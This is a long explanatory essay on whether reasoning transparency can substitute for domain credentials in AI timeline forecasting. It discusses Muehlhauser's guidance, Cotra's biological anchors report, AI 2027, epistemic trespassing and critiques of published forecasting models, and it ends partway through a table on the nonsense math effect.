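# Reasoning transparency as a substitute for domain credentials in AI forecasting

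## What reasoning transparency asks of an analyst

Reasoning transparency is a way of writing an analysis so that readers can see how confident the author is in each main claim, what supports it, and how much to change their minds. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote the standard account for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The practice matters a good deal in forecasting advanced AI because generalist analysts, who work across fields and write on questions outside their formal training, wrote several of the best-known reports.

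A typical AI forecasting report is very long and ends with a date, or a range of dates, for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast depends on claims about how much computation a brain performs, how fast chips get cheaper, how quickly researchers find better training methods and how much companies will spend. For most of these claims, the author lacks domain credentials (degrees, posts and peer-reviewed publications in the relevant field). Readers can assess a claim directly, by checking the evidence and reasoning themselves, or indirectly, by looking at signs about its author, such as credentials, record, interests and the agreement of others. Readers who go by credentials alone will dismiss the report without reading it. Those who want to assess it directly need a lot of help from the author, which reasoning transparency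 tries to provide.

Open Philanthropy advertised "generalist" Research Analyst roles in February 2018 and hired five people from that round (Muehlhauser, 2019). Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder and former chief executive, gave a reason for hiring generalists in an interview with Robert Wiblin, excerpted as *Karnofsky on forecasting and what science does*. He argued that universities reward new insight, while working out when transformative AI will arrive mostly means pulling existing knowledge together for a decision, which academia has no place for. For the job, he wanted someone who knew the science of forecasting deeply and understood what a person can realistically say about the world 20 years out. He pointed to David Roodman, who reviewed the research on incarceration and crime for Open Philanthropy and found fatal flaws in about half of the prestigious studies he tried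 to redo. Many journals then rejected his work.

The argument explains why a generalist might be the only person working on a question, but the inputs to that question may still have experts. For example, how much computation a brain performs is a question for neuroscientists, regardless of who is asking or why.

### The GiveWell model

The practice took shape at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded. In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Muehlhauser (2013) told him that mathematicians can usually tell good mathematics from bad, but an analysis that mixes intuition, expert opinion and half-conflicting studies is much harder to grade and harder to check for bias. Karnofsky answered that every statement on GiveWell's site should have a visible basis. The site should say "we'd guess" for a guess, link to any longer chain of reasoning, and cite a document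 or conversation in a footnote that quotes the key passage. GiveWell's *Our Approach to Transparency*, last updated in January 2024, explains that any good giving decision involves judgement calls, so the staff publish theirs for others to criticise. Readers can also assume that a statement without a link or footnote has no further support.

Karnofsky estimated that writing up the research took perhaps half of the total research time, but he also thought the writing improved the research so much that he would do almost as much of it without outside readers.

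Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, doubted that anyone checked the majority of GiveWell's claims. He attributed its credibility to spot-checks, in which a reader could pick any claim that looked unlikely and click through until its basis was clear. Some readers did a lot of this, some did a little, and some relied on other people's endorsements. So even in the model case, a few readers checked a sample of the claims and others trusted those readers. Spot-checking seems fine for a charity review, where the conclusion rests on many facts of roughly equal weight. It works less well for a forecast that depends on two or three numbers, because a reader can look up forty footnotes without checking the number that most affects the forecast date.

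### What Muehlhauser recommends

Muehlhauser starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" He breaks it into eight smaller questions, about the fairness of the presentation, the author's expertise, the author's trustworthiness and conflicts of interest, the research process and its shortcuts, the author's confidence in each substantive claim, the support for each claim, the main takeaways and what would change the author's mind about them, and access to any data. Scientific journals already help answer several of these through methods sections, conflict-of-interest statements and open data. But he complains that researchers say little in their papers about how confident they are in each claim, and that they sometimes cite an entire book without a page number.

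Muehlhauser cites GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds insecticide-treated bed nets, as a relatively "extreme" example of reasoning transparency. The review opens with a summary whose points link to longer sections. It has 125 endnotes, archived copies of most sources, a list of open questions and a link to a separate review of the evidence on nets, which GiveWell wrote to the same standard. Muehlhauser thinks this level of transparency isn't worth the effort for most analysts.

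His three main recommendations for everyone else are to open with a linked summary of the key takeaways, to indicate which considerations matter most to those takeaways, and to indicate throughout how confident they are in major claims and what support they have. He admits that he broke the second in a report on carbohydrates and obesity, which never made clear how heavily he had relied on randomised trials.

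An analyst can express confidence with a word such as "plausible" or, where the claim deserves the effort, a probability. Muehlhauser lists eighteen kinds of support for a claim. The stronger kinds include careful examination of studies that the author feels qualified to assess. The weaker ones include shallow skimming of studies the author feels "only weakly able to assess", vague impressions, general intuitions, and a source that the author can no longer remember but thought trustworthy at the time. In his own reports, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" on whether a wrist-worn sleep tracker agrees with laboratory measurement. He also guessed that a better measure of sleep might cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and told readers that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be off by an order of magnitude.

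Several items on that list require analysts to disclose how competent they are. A generalist who follows the list honestly has to admit a lack of training for each claim it affects, which is more useful than a line in a biography.

### Confidence, support and workings

An author who follows the document closely can tell readers how confident they are in a claim and what kind of support it has, and can publish the spreadsheet, code or step-by-step calculation behind a result so that others can rerun it. These three things are easy to confuse, and a report can include plenty of one but little of the others.

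Two of Muehlhauser's examples give probabilities as percentages but arrive at them in different ways. Roodman used a statistical model to estimate a 0.70% chance per decade of an extreme solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 11.6%. Muehlhauser himself used intuition to estimate the probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious. His report included a table comparing the animals on four factors, and he explained that he had filled it in after choosing the probabilities and reflecting on what seemed to have swayed him. Without that explanation, most readers would assume he had derived the probabilities from the table.

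The document puts sharing data and code among its secondary recommendations, with the qualifier "when possible". Its examples range from 800 megabytes for Roodman's incarceration review to a 27-row spreadsheet of candidate case studies. With published workings, a reader can confirm that the result follows from the inputs and can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see which of them move the result. Neither check shows that the inputs were right. This matters for AI forecasts because they depend on judgement-set parameters, which the analyst chose rather than fitted to data. The file contains little more than the value of such a parameter, so the reader has to go back to the kind of support the analyst stated for it, which may be "a general intuition".

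### When the reasoning is too costly to explain

An author can also satisfy the norm without showing the reasoning. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, Open Philanthropy had written that it was not clearly possible to build an advanced AI agent free of a certain class of problems. Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote that the reasoning behind this judgement "cannot be easily summarized" because it came from reading and many informal conversations, and referred interested readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser presents this as transparent writing, and in a sense it is, because readers learn what kind of support the claim has. But they can't check the reasoning, so they can only change their minds by trusting the author. They still have to assess the claim indirectly, and the author's credentials would have been some help with that.

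An analyst may be unable to show some of their reasoning. Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) illustrates this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Its tree search produces a sequence of board positions that a player can follow as an argument, but the neural network that works alongside it produces no such argument. If an experienced analyst's judgement is similarly divided, requiring visible reasoning will favour whatever part is easiest to write down.

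According to *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy used to publish an in-depth write-up of most grants. It dropped that default in September 2016, more than a year before Muehlhauser's document. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) described a growing gap between the reasons staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could practically share. For example, two blog posts on why AI risk deserved philanthropic money had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, plus time from many colleagues, and still gave only a broad outline. The general public never saw the full case, so its criticism seldom helped, and staff relied mostly on feedback from the communities that knew the issues best. Karnofsky also used the word "transparency" less because he thought it sounded too comprehensive. Coefficient Giving's *The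 Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the old radical transparency "didn't scale well" and that openness is now one value among several.

Open Philanthropy published its longest public reports on AI after 2016, so it had hardly abandoned reasoning transparency. But the organisation most closely tied to the norm had singled out AI as a subject on which the drawbacks of a full public explanation were too great.

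### From disclosing expertise to doing without it

The second of Muehlhauser's eight questions is how much expertise the author has in the area. He wants authors to disclose this, along with their biases and shortcuts, but he doesn't claim anywhere in the document that disclosure makes up for a lack of expertise.

He later moved some way towards that claim. In *Features that make a report especially helpful to me*, posted as lukeprog (2022), he wrote for researchers he might commission that strong reasoning transparency was in most cases perhaps the most important feature he looked for. He listed training in calibration, the skill of being right about 80% of the time when one says 80%, as a separate item. He mentioned training in the report's subject only in a footnote, as also important but harder to acquire quickly. He still asked for outside reviews, possibly from experts with opposing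 views. He placed Open Philanthropy's reports on the future of AI below his strongest examples, among work that was more speculative or less thorough than Roodman's.

The stronger claim, that visible reasoning can stand in for credentials, emerged from practice. In 2018 and 2019, Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide a growing budget among causes, and it wanted a firmer basis for its AI timelines than deference and earlier conversations. A generalist on its staff took up the question. When a funder sets budgets using the resulting forecast, or an official quotes it, they rely on the published reasoning as people in other fields rely on credentials, whether or not anyone has argued that it can serve that purpose.

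These are the reports that matter most here:

- Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the brain and an assumed rate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance.
- Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, splits the case for catastrophe into premises with a probability on each, and drew a set of invited reviews, meaning comments from reviewers whom the author or the author's organisation chose.
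- Tom Davidson, at the same organisation, published two reports in 2021, one on how to set a probability for advanced AI from very little information and the other on whether such AI could cause explosive economic growth.
- Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how fast AI might go from automating a modest share of human work to automating nearly all of it.
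- *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a dated scenario backed by a forecasting model that extrapolates AI systems' time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

These authors lacked credentials to varying degrees. Some had studied computer science, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but none held an academic post in machine learning, economics or neuroscience when they wrote.

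Defenders of reasoning transparency hold that stated confidence levels, visible reasoning and published workings let readers judge an AI forecast on its merits, so that the analyst's qualifications matter much less. Critics reply that workings make numbers that somebody more or less picked look better founded than they are. A commenter under a 2022 repost of Muehlhauser's document made the same complaint about citations, saying that authors use them to look rigorous and expect nobody to follow them up.

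A third position is that readers also need indicators from outside the argument, such as credentials, interests, independent agreement and a track record of predictions scored against what happened. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that honest contrarians who want extra credence from outsiders should point to strong outside indicators. When Muehlhauser put that to Karnofsky in 2013, Karnofsky did not fully agree. He thought a strong enough argument could make up for seriously weak outside indicators.

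## The case that visible reasoning lets readers judge the claim itself

If a strong argument can make up for weak credentials, readers need a way to tell that an argument is strong. In *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who spot-checks claims in nonfiction books, calls a work epistemically legible when readers can easily identify which claims its conclusion depends on and work out how to check them. She distinguishes legibility from correctness. If someone gives a figure for English GDP in 1700 and names the tax records and technique behind it, the claim is very legible even if the number is made up. "Historically, England was rich" is much less legible because it gives readers almost nothing to check.

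Defenders of generalist AI forecasting also argue that readers can replace an input they reject, that no single discipline has authority over the question, that anyone can find errors in published reasoning, and that people who have to act anyway are better off with an explicit model than with a hunch.

### Replacing one input

A published model lets readers accept some parts of a forecast and reject others. Someone who thinks hardware will get cheaper faster than Cotra assumed in her 2020 report can change that one assumption, keep the others and see how far the predicted date of transformative AI moves. When a professor announces without showing any reasoning that transformative AI is fifty years away, readers can only believe it or not. Van Nostrand says more generally that legible work is easier to agree with in part.

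Several readers have replaced assumptions in Cotra's report with their own. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists the assumptions that one reader thought were inaccurate, substitutes new best guesses and gets earlier dates. The reader says the disagreements came first, and that the post would have argued for later dates if the disagreements had supported them. The post links to its notebook and spreadsheets, so others can repeat the exercise. Another user of Cotra's model discarded all six of her biological comparisons and entered his own probability distribution for the computation required.

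Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds is a larger example. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her model left out AI systems speeding up research before transformative AI arrived. Davidson kept her focus on computation and added that effect.

The argument only works for readers who can propose better inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* reports the results of Cotra's model under three sets of her own assumptions. The median date for transformative AI is 2040 on the aggressive set, 2050 on her best guesses and 2090 on the conservative set. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2% to 45%. Readers who know nothing about brains or chips can move the median by 50 years by switching between these sets, but they can't tell which set is most plausible. For that they need to ask a neuroscientist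 or a hardware engineer, and then they are relying on credentials again. This is still better than trusting one person for the whole forecast, because they only have to trust each specialist on his or her own subject.

Replacing inputs also doesn't help readers who reject the model's structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Cotra's premises were "clearly false" but had no better number to offer. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion he started in late 2025, he summarised his old reply to her, which was that neither of them knew, but that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late.

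### A question that no discipline owns

Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive requires knowledge of neuroscience, machine learning, the semiconductor industry and economics. Credentials in one of these fields don't establish expertise in the others, so no single degree or job qualifies someone to answer the whole question.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is also common in ordinary research, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them requires combining evidence or techniques from two or more fields. Explaining the end-Cretaceous mass extinction, for instance,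 takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. On his definition, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Few people meet that standard in every field that bears on AI timelines, so a machine learning professor who names a date is usually trespassing too.

So far this helps the generalist, but Ballantyne concludes that all trespassers should be less confident. He considers three defences: that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, that the trespassers' own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks they rarely have good reason to claim any of these.

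A generalist is most likely to use the last defence, since the job is to assess evidence in unfamiliar fields. Ballantyne reviews psychological research on how well skills transfer and finds it gives little encouragement. In one study he describes, Samuel Wineburg asked professional historians and high-school students to explain the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did better than historians trained in other areas, but the historians as a group did better than the students. A good generalist might therefore do better than the public but worse than the specialists. Even that is hard to establish without a track record in the new field, and general advice such as "consider both sides" isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the evidence for the other side. Ballantyne was also writing about experts who leave a home field, which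 some generalists never had.

He doesn't want everyone to stay at home, though. He suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and he has no objection to investigating another field without holding a confident opinion about it. People who want to hold confident opinions have a few options:

- They can acquire the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess its claims about free will.
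- They can limit their confidence to narrower questions that fall within their own field.
- They can make conditional claims, of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows".
- They can work with colleagues from the other field, who test the answer against evidence the trespasser lacks.

A published forecasting model does well on the third of these. Cotra's model can be read as a long conditional: if training takes this much computation, and prices and budgets change at these rates, then someone can afford it by a certain year. A generalist can reasonably be confident in that conditional without being confident about the brain. Readers go wrong when they quote the year and leave out the conditions.

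Open Philanthropy also tried to avoid trespassing, or judging questions outside its expertise, without help from experts. Shah recalled in Yudkowsky's discussion that its big reports generally took more than a year and ended with time-consuming expert review. Ballantyne leaves open how a trespasser can tell whether a colleague represents the field well, or what to do if equally qualified experts disagree with that colleague.

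Other writers have tried to give outsiders more room. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a fair question about AI timelines, because no single discipline can reasonably claim the whole subject. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the other field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously.

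According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), an expert witness who merely says that she isn't speaking as an expert is still trespassing. That rule seems too strict for a forecaster whose readers have the spreadsheet, since they can check some of the reasoning and a jury mostly can't. But it seems about right when an official repeats the forecast to people who will never see the spreadsheet.

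If no discipline owns AI forecasting, that supports letting a generalist combine the parts of a forecast, but not letting the generalist choose each part, because the parts often do belong to a discipline. The lack of an owner also means that fewer experts have worked on the methods. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available way to get a best-guess estimate, but he contrasted it with climate modelling, which large numbers of experts had worked on for decades.

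### Errors that anyone can find

Credentialed institutions also make mistakes, and those mistakes can last a long time if nobody can see the reasoning. Van Nostrand gives an example from early in the covid pandemic, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization said that the virus wasn't airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. Neither justified the claim, and when she searched for its basis in February 2021, she couldn't find it. A researcher eventually concluded that the number probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens. That work took somewhere between dozens and hundreds of hours, most of which a citation would have saved.

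She contrasts this with the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset*, which she considers very wrong. Dweck described her experiments so precisely, down to the words of praise each group of children heard, that critics could object to specific details. Scott Alexander, for example, pointed out that the whole intervention consisted of changing three short words in a sentence.

Published code lets anyone who can run it judge a forecast for themselves. An outsider writing as titotal found problems in the model behind *AI 2027* without needing permission or a university post. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters whose work was criticized, checked a draft of titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, for errors.

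But someone has to do the checking, and a work that looks easy to check can mislead even a practised checker. When Van Nostrand read James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* in late 2019, she expected it to be her easiest spot check because Scott labelled his sources and claims so carefully. Two years later, she looked up his date for the first walled, territorial state and found a walled city 3,000 years older. While trying to reconcile the dates, she noticed that Scott hadn't defined "state" in the preface, introduction or first three chapters of a book about the earliest states. Scott's labelling was genuine and most of the book held up, but the labelling had distracted her from the missing definition.

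Some writers fake legibility on purpose. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with exact, well-cited numbers of neurons and neurotransmitters but never explain what the pill does to them. An honest forecaster can have a similar problem if they document chip prices thoroughly but connect them to the arrival of transformative AI in a single sentence.

Finding an error is also different from disagreeing with a judgement. If a formula refers to the wrong cell, anyone can correct it and everyone will agree that the new version is better, but if a parameter was set by judgement, there is no correct value for a critic to replace it with.

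Readers also have to be careful about what they conclude from the errors that critics find. Van Nostrand is much more likely to stop engaging with an illegible argument than a legible one, and she worries that this penalises legible authors by drawing more of the criticism to them. Counting known faults can therefore favour the worse forecast. A forecast with published code may accumulate a long list of faults, while a vague prediction accumulates none because nobody could work out what it meant.

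### A flawed model or an unstated hunch

Funders, governments and people choosing careers have to act before anyone settles how soon transformative AI could arrive. They will rely on some view of the timing, even if they never write it down. So a flawed model should be compared with the guess they would otherwise use.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes a careful version of this argument. He concedes most of what the critics say. Cotra's model treats transformative AI as the product of brute-force trial and error, which he thinks is almost certainly not how developers will build it. The model also treats computation as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't, and ignores already identifiable factors that are almost certain to matter. He therefore uses the model, together with informal reasoning about what it leaves out, to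 decide which probabilities he would have trouble taking seriously, rather than to find the most likely year.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

In the 2060 row, Karnofsky explains how he gets from Cotra's model to a probability. Cotra estimates that developers would by then be able to afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He usually translates mild surprise into 60% or 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of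 proof.

A bound can also be wrong. In 2021, Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability above 50% for 2036. In the 2025 discussion, he wrote that he now put it above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier view might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he said that very few people had contradicted him at the time with comparably specific statements that now looked more correct, and credited Kokotajlo as an exception.

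Karnofsky also argued that good decisions don't require good predictions. A range of 10% to 50% by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. This is a reasonable defence of the decisions, but it makes the model look less important. As another participant pointed out, in 2016, four years before Cotra's report came out, Karnofsky had already published his view that the chance within 20 years was above 10% and had said that it affected how highly he prioritised AI risk.

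### Whether the best available argument should change anyone's mind

Shah is more willing to rely on the model. He called forecasts based on computation "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches", and admitted that the argument was kind of crazy in an absolute sense. He was most worried about the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by a roughly constant amount across different domains, which allows a forecaster to compare brains with neural networks. The main support for this assumption was an eight-page document. Because the reasoning was visible, he could at least list what would persuade him: a clear rule for choosing what to measure, more comparisons, the same comparisons for 1950 or 2000, and a theory of why the gap should be constant.

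Another participant asked whether it was a mistake to change one's mind a lot because of an argument that was crazy but the best available. Shah thought it often wasn't, because people who start with only a vague opinion can learn a lot from any argument with some connection to reality. The participant replied that the best available model may just be the one somebody has worked out in the most detail, which doesn't make it likely to be right.

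They were disagreeing about how much weight a reader should give a model. Suppose a reader puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 20%, and then reads a model that puts it at 50%. If she thinks the model has a one in ten chance of being roughly right, and keeps her old view otherwise, her new estimate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%. If she gives the model even odds, it is 35%. Shah clarified that he gave Cotra's approach a "medium" probability of being a good general framework. He agreed that it would usually be a mistake to update heavily on a model whose only merit was being the clearest. He also thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt the model's probabilities directly, ignore other arguments, or act in ways that would turn out badly if the model were somewhat wrong.

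Yudkowsky preferred saying "I don't know" to saying a lot of wrong things. One participant replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates himself. In 2017, he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, though he described the bet as not very serious. The participant thought it would be unfair to excuse people for joking predictions while blaming others for hundred-page reports. This supports the case for explicit models, since someone who declines to give a forecast may still have one.

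A similar dispute followed titotal's critique of *AI 2027* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. titotal had objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and a reader asked which less shoddy ones they should use. A commenter replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that Soviet output would overtake America's. The commenter thought people would have been better off without Samuelson's model, even if it was the best available or came from the most prestigious source.

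Samuelson's credentials were about as good as an economist's can be, so the example counts against trusting formal models but doesn't support relying on credentials. The same commenter's other example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe during the 2010s. It became much less convincing after other researchers found a spreadsheet error that had left several countries out of an average. The bad model did harm for a while, but others could correct it once they knew how the calculation had been done.

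The reader who had asked the question then clarified that by "model" he also meant intuition, which doesn't deserve special trust just because nobody has written it down. That seems right, but it changes the claim, because an explicit model is now preferable only if it is more accurate than the intuition it replaces.

titotal's own advice was to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. Critics replied that it's hard to choose such a plan without at least a vague idea of how likely the different outcomes are, and that the best plans for short and long timelines can conflict. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, for instance, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise.

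Gregory Lewis, another commenter, suggested that if titotal is right, people who still want to use models should collect a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and put very little weight on *AI 2027*. Cotra's report combines six biological comparisons and, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, covers more than 20 orders of magnitude of computation. But all six are estimates of the same quantity, so they are all wrong together if computation isn't what matters most. Lewis's wider collection would protect readers against that, although they would still have to judge how much weight each model deserves.

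## The case that published workings make arbitrary numbers look well founded

Critics of AI forecasting worry that a spreadsheet, a simulation and a hundred pages of explanation make a forecast more convincing than its inputs justify, even if the analyst is honest about every input. If they are right, readers of transparent forecasts are still deferring to apparent authority, based on how rigorous the work looks rather than on the forecaster's credentials.

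### From a guess to a decimal

The process starts with inputs that could reasonably take many values. Suppose an analyst wants to know when developers will be able to afford to train a transformative model. She judges that training would take a billion times (nine factors of ten) more computation than anyone can afford today, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets will add a factor of ten every four and a half years. Multiplying the two gives 40.5 years. But she could have defended anything from six to twelve factors of ten, and anything from three to six years for each, which would give answers from 18 to 72 years.

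A careful analyst would enter the ranges for both inputs as probability distributions and write code that draws thousands of values from each. The output is a smooth curve with a median and a 90% interval. But she chose the ends and shapes of the distributions by judgement too, and running the code adds no evidence about either input.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalled going through the spreadsheet for Cotra's 2020 model, changing each parameter to a value he thought more correct, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of her 2050. Yudkowsky asked why people don't just admit that the intuition comes first and that they then hunt for parameters they like. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found cause and effect hard to separate. He agreed that people have a strong general tendency to fit models to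 their intuitions, and he embraced this because a model helps him articulate and refine what he already thinks. That seems like a good use of a model, but a reader who sees only the finished spreadsheet can't tell whether the analyst started from the inputs or from the date.

People then repeat the date without its conditions. Yudkowsky wrote that Cotra had put the median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) 30 years away. Matthew Barnett replied that she had forecast something more demanding, software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Barnett still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for that, though his own was about 2045. If Yudkowsky could leave out the definition after writing a long critique of the report, journalists and officials probably will too.

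Authors sometimes make a number more prominent by putting it in the title. The *AI 2027* team held a survey to choose the title, and Kokotajlo wrote that discussions had convinced him it should be short and include "27". Another member of the team insisted that the scenario was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that this was clear on the website. With hindsight, Kokotajlo preferred *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which had been his third choice. Other participants defended the published title because they doubted the alternatives would have attracted as much attention.

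### Why weak groups turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that quantification is most useful to groups whose personal authority is weak. Outsiders let a secure elite decide by expert judgement, but they ask a distrusted group for rules and calculations that don't seem to depend on who carries them out. Porter described quantification as a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide". His examples include the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed increasingly formal cost-benefit analysis in the twentieth century as powerful opponents challenged its dams and other water projects.

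A professor of machine learning can say "fifty years" in an interview and expect people to take it seriously, while a generalist forecaster without a university post has to show a calculation. The forecaster still determines the answer by choosing the inputs, but readers mostly see the calculation.

Porter's thesis explains why someone would want to publish a model, but it doesn't show that the model's numbers are bad. Rules also restrain the people who adopt them, because an engineer with a published method finds it harder to justify a favourite dam that fails the test. Cotra's spreadsheet restrained her in a similar way, since Kokotajlo could identify exactly which parameters he would have set differently.

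### The expensive suit

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described the effect of Open Philanthropy's published numbers much more harshly. He asked readers to imagine a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Someone is yelling at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to pay attention. Then somebody in a much more expensive suit stands up and says that their own expert analysis does suggest a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. They add that this has a 25% chance of causing real harms, such as many passengers having to swim to the next destination.

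The speaker concedes some danger with both numbers, so nobody can accuse them of ignoring it. Yudkowsky thought public concessions, such as a 10% probability of AGI by 2036, had worked the same way. He took Cotra's median and Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5% for an AI catastrophe as typical of Open Philanthropy's thinking. He believed these views had controlled the organisation's funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of beliefs he considered saner. He invited anyone who knew better to contradict him.

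Several people who knew Open Philanthropy did so. Shah agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% risk of ruin were fair summaries of its position around 2020, but he didn't recall it doing anything mainly to promote them. He thought it had published the reports to advance discussion. When he worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, one of its staff declined to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match.

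Another participant called the ship image "pretty disanalogous", because the person in the suit would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner. The participant had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky quoted. Yudkowsky replied that whether this excused the person in the suit depended on what would have happened without them. He said Open Philanthropy may have imagined that even fewer people would have listened to the warnings otherwise, but that this wasn't clear to him.

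Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and "put their reasoning in public to let others engage". He conceded that the authors' jobs at a big funder were somewhat confounding, but thought this mattered much less than having anyone push the conversation forward at that level of detail. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest, but thought they had still ended up with absurd and self-serving beliefs, because it is very hard to stop one's timelines from being influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends, and Open Philanthropy hadn't realised how hard.

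He also said that he probably wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but possibly something to build on. Another reply pointed out that the report hadn't claimed high confidence in its assumptions, and that its footnotes mentioned advisers with shorter timelines. The two sides partly disagreed about where the caveats needed to appear.

The replies also show how many earlier dates were circulating without a report behind them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, described a 2017 exercise in which colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. The median of their eight medians was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report predicted. Open Philanthropy's own reports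 also disagreed. Shah recalled that Davidson's 2021 report on setting a probability from very little information gave significantly later dates than Cotra's, and his 2023 report significantly earlier ones. People remember Cotra's 2050, perhaps because she documented it so thoroughly, but perhaps also because some of the earlier dates were private. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously and asked the audience not to repeat what they said.

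None of this isolates the effect of published workings. The suit in Yudkowsky's image represents money and status, and Open Philanthropy had both. Shah agreed that some communities had deferred to it a lot, but he guessed that this came more from its reputation for good thinking than from its grants. He added that the rationalist community, the online circle around LessWrong, defers to Yudkowsky for similar reasons. This counts against the critics' account, because Yudkowsky earned that deference without publishing a spreadsheet of AI timelines. People may defer to whoever they already think is clever, whether or not that person publishes workings.

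### Nonsense equations and trivial charts

Experiments can separate the effect of apparent rigour from the effect of the person presenting it. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job prospects after prison. Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract.

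Participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The standard deviation was 21 points, so the effect was a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. It also varied by field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
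| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

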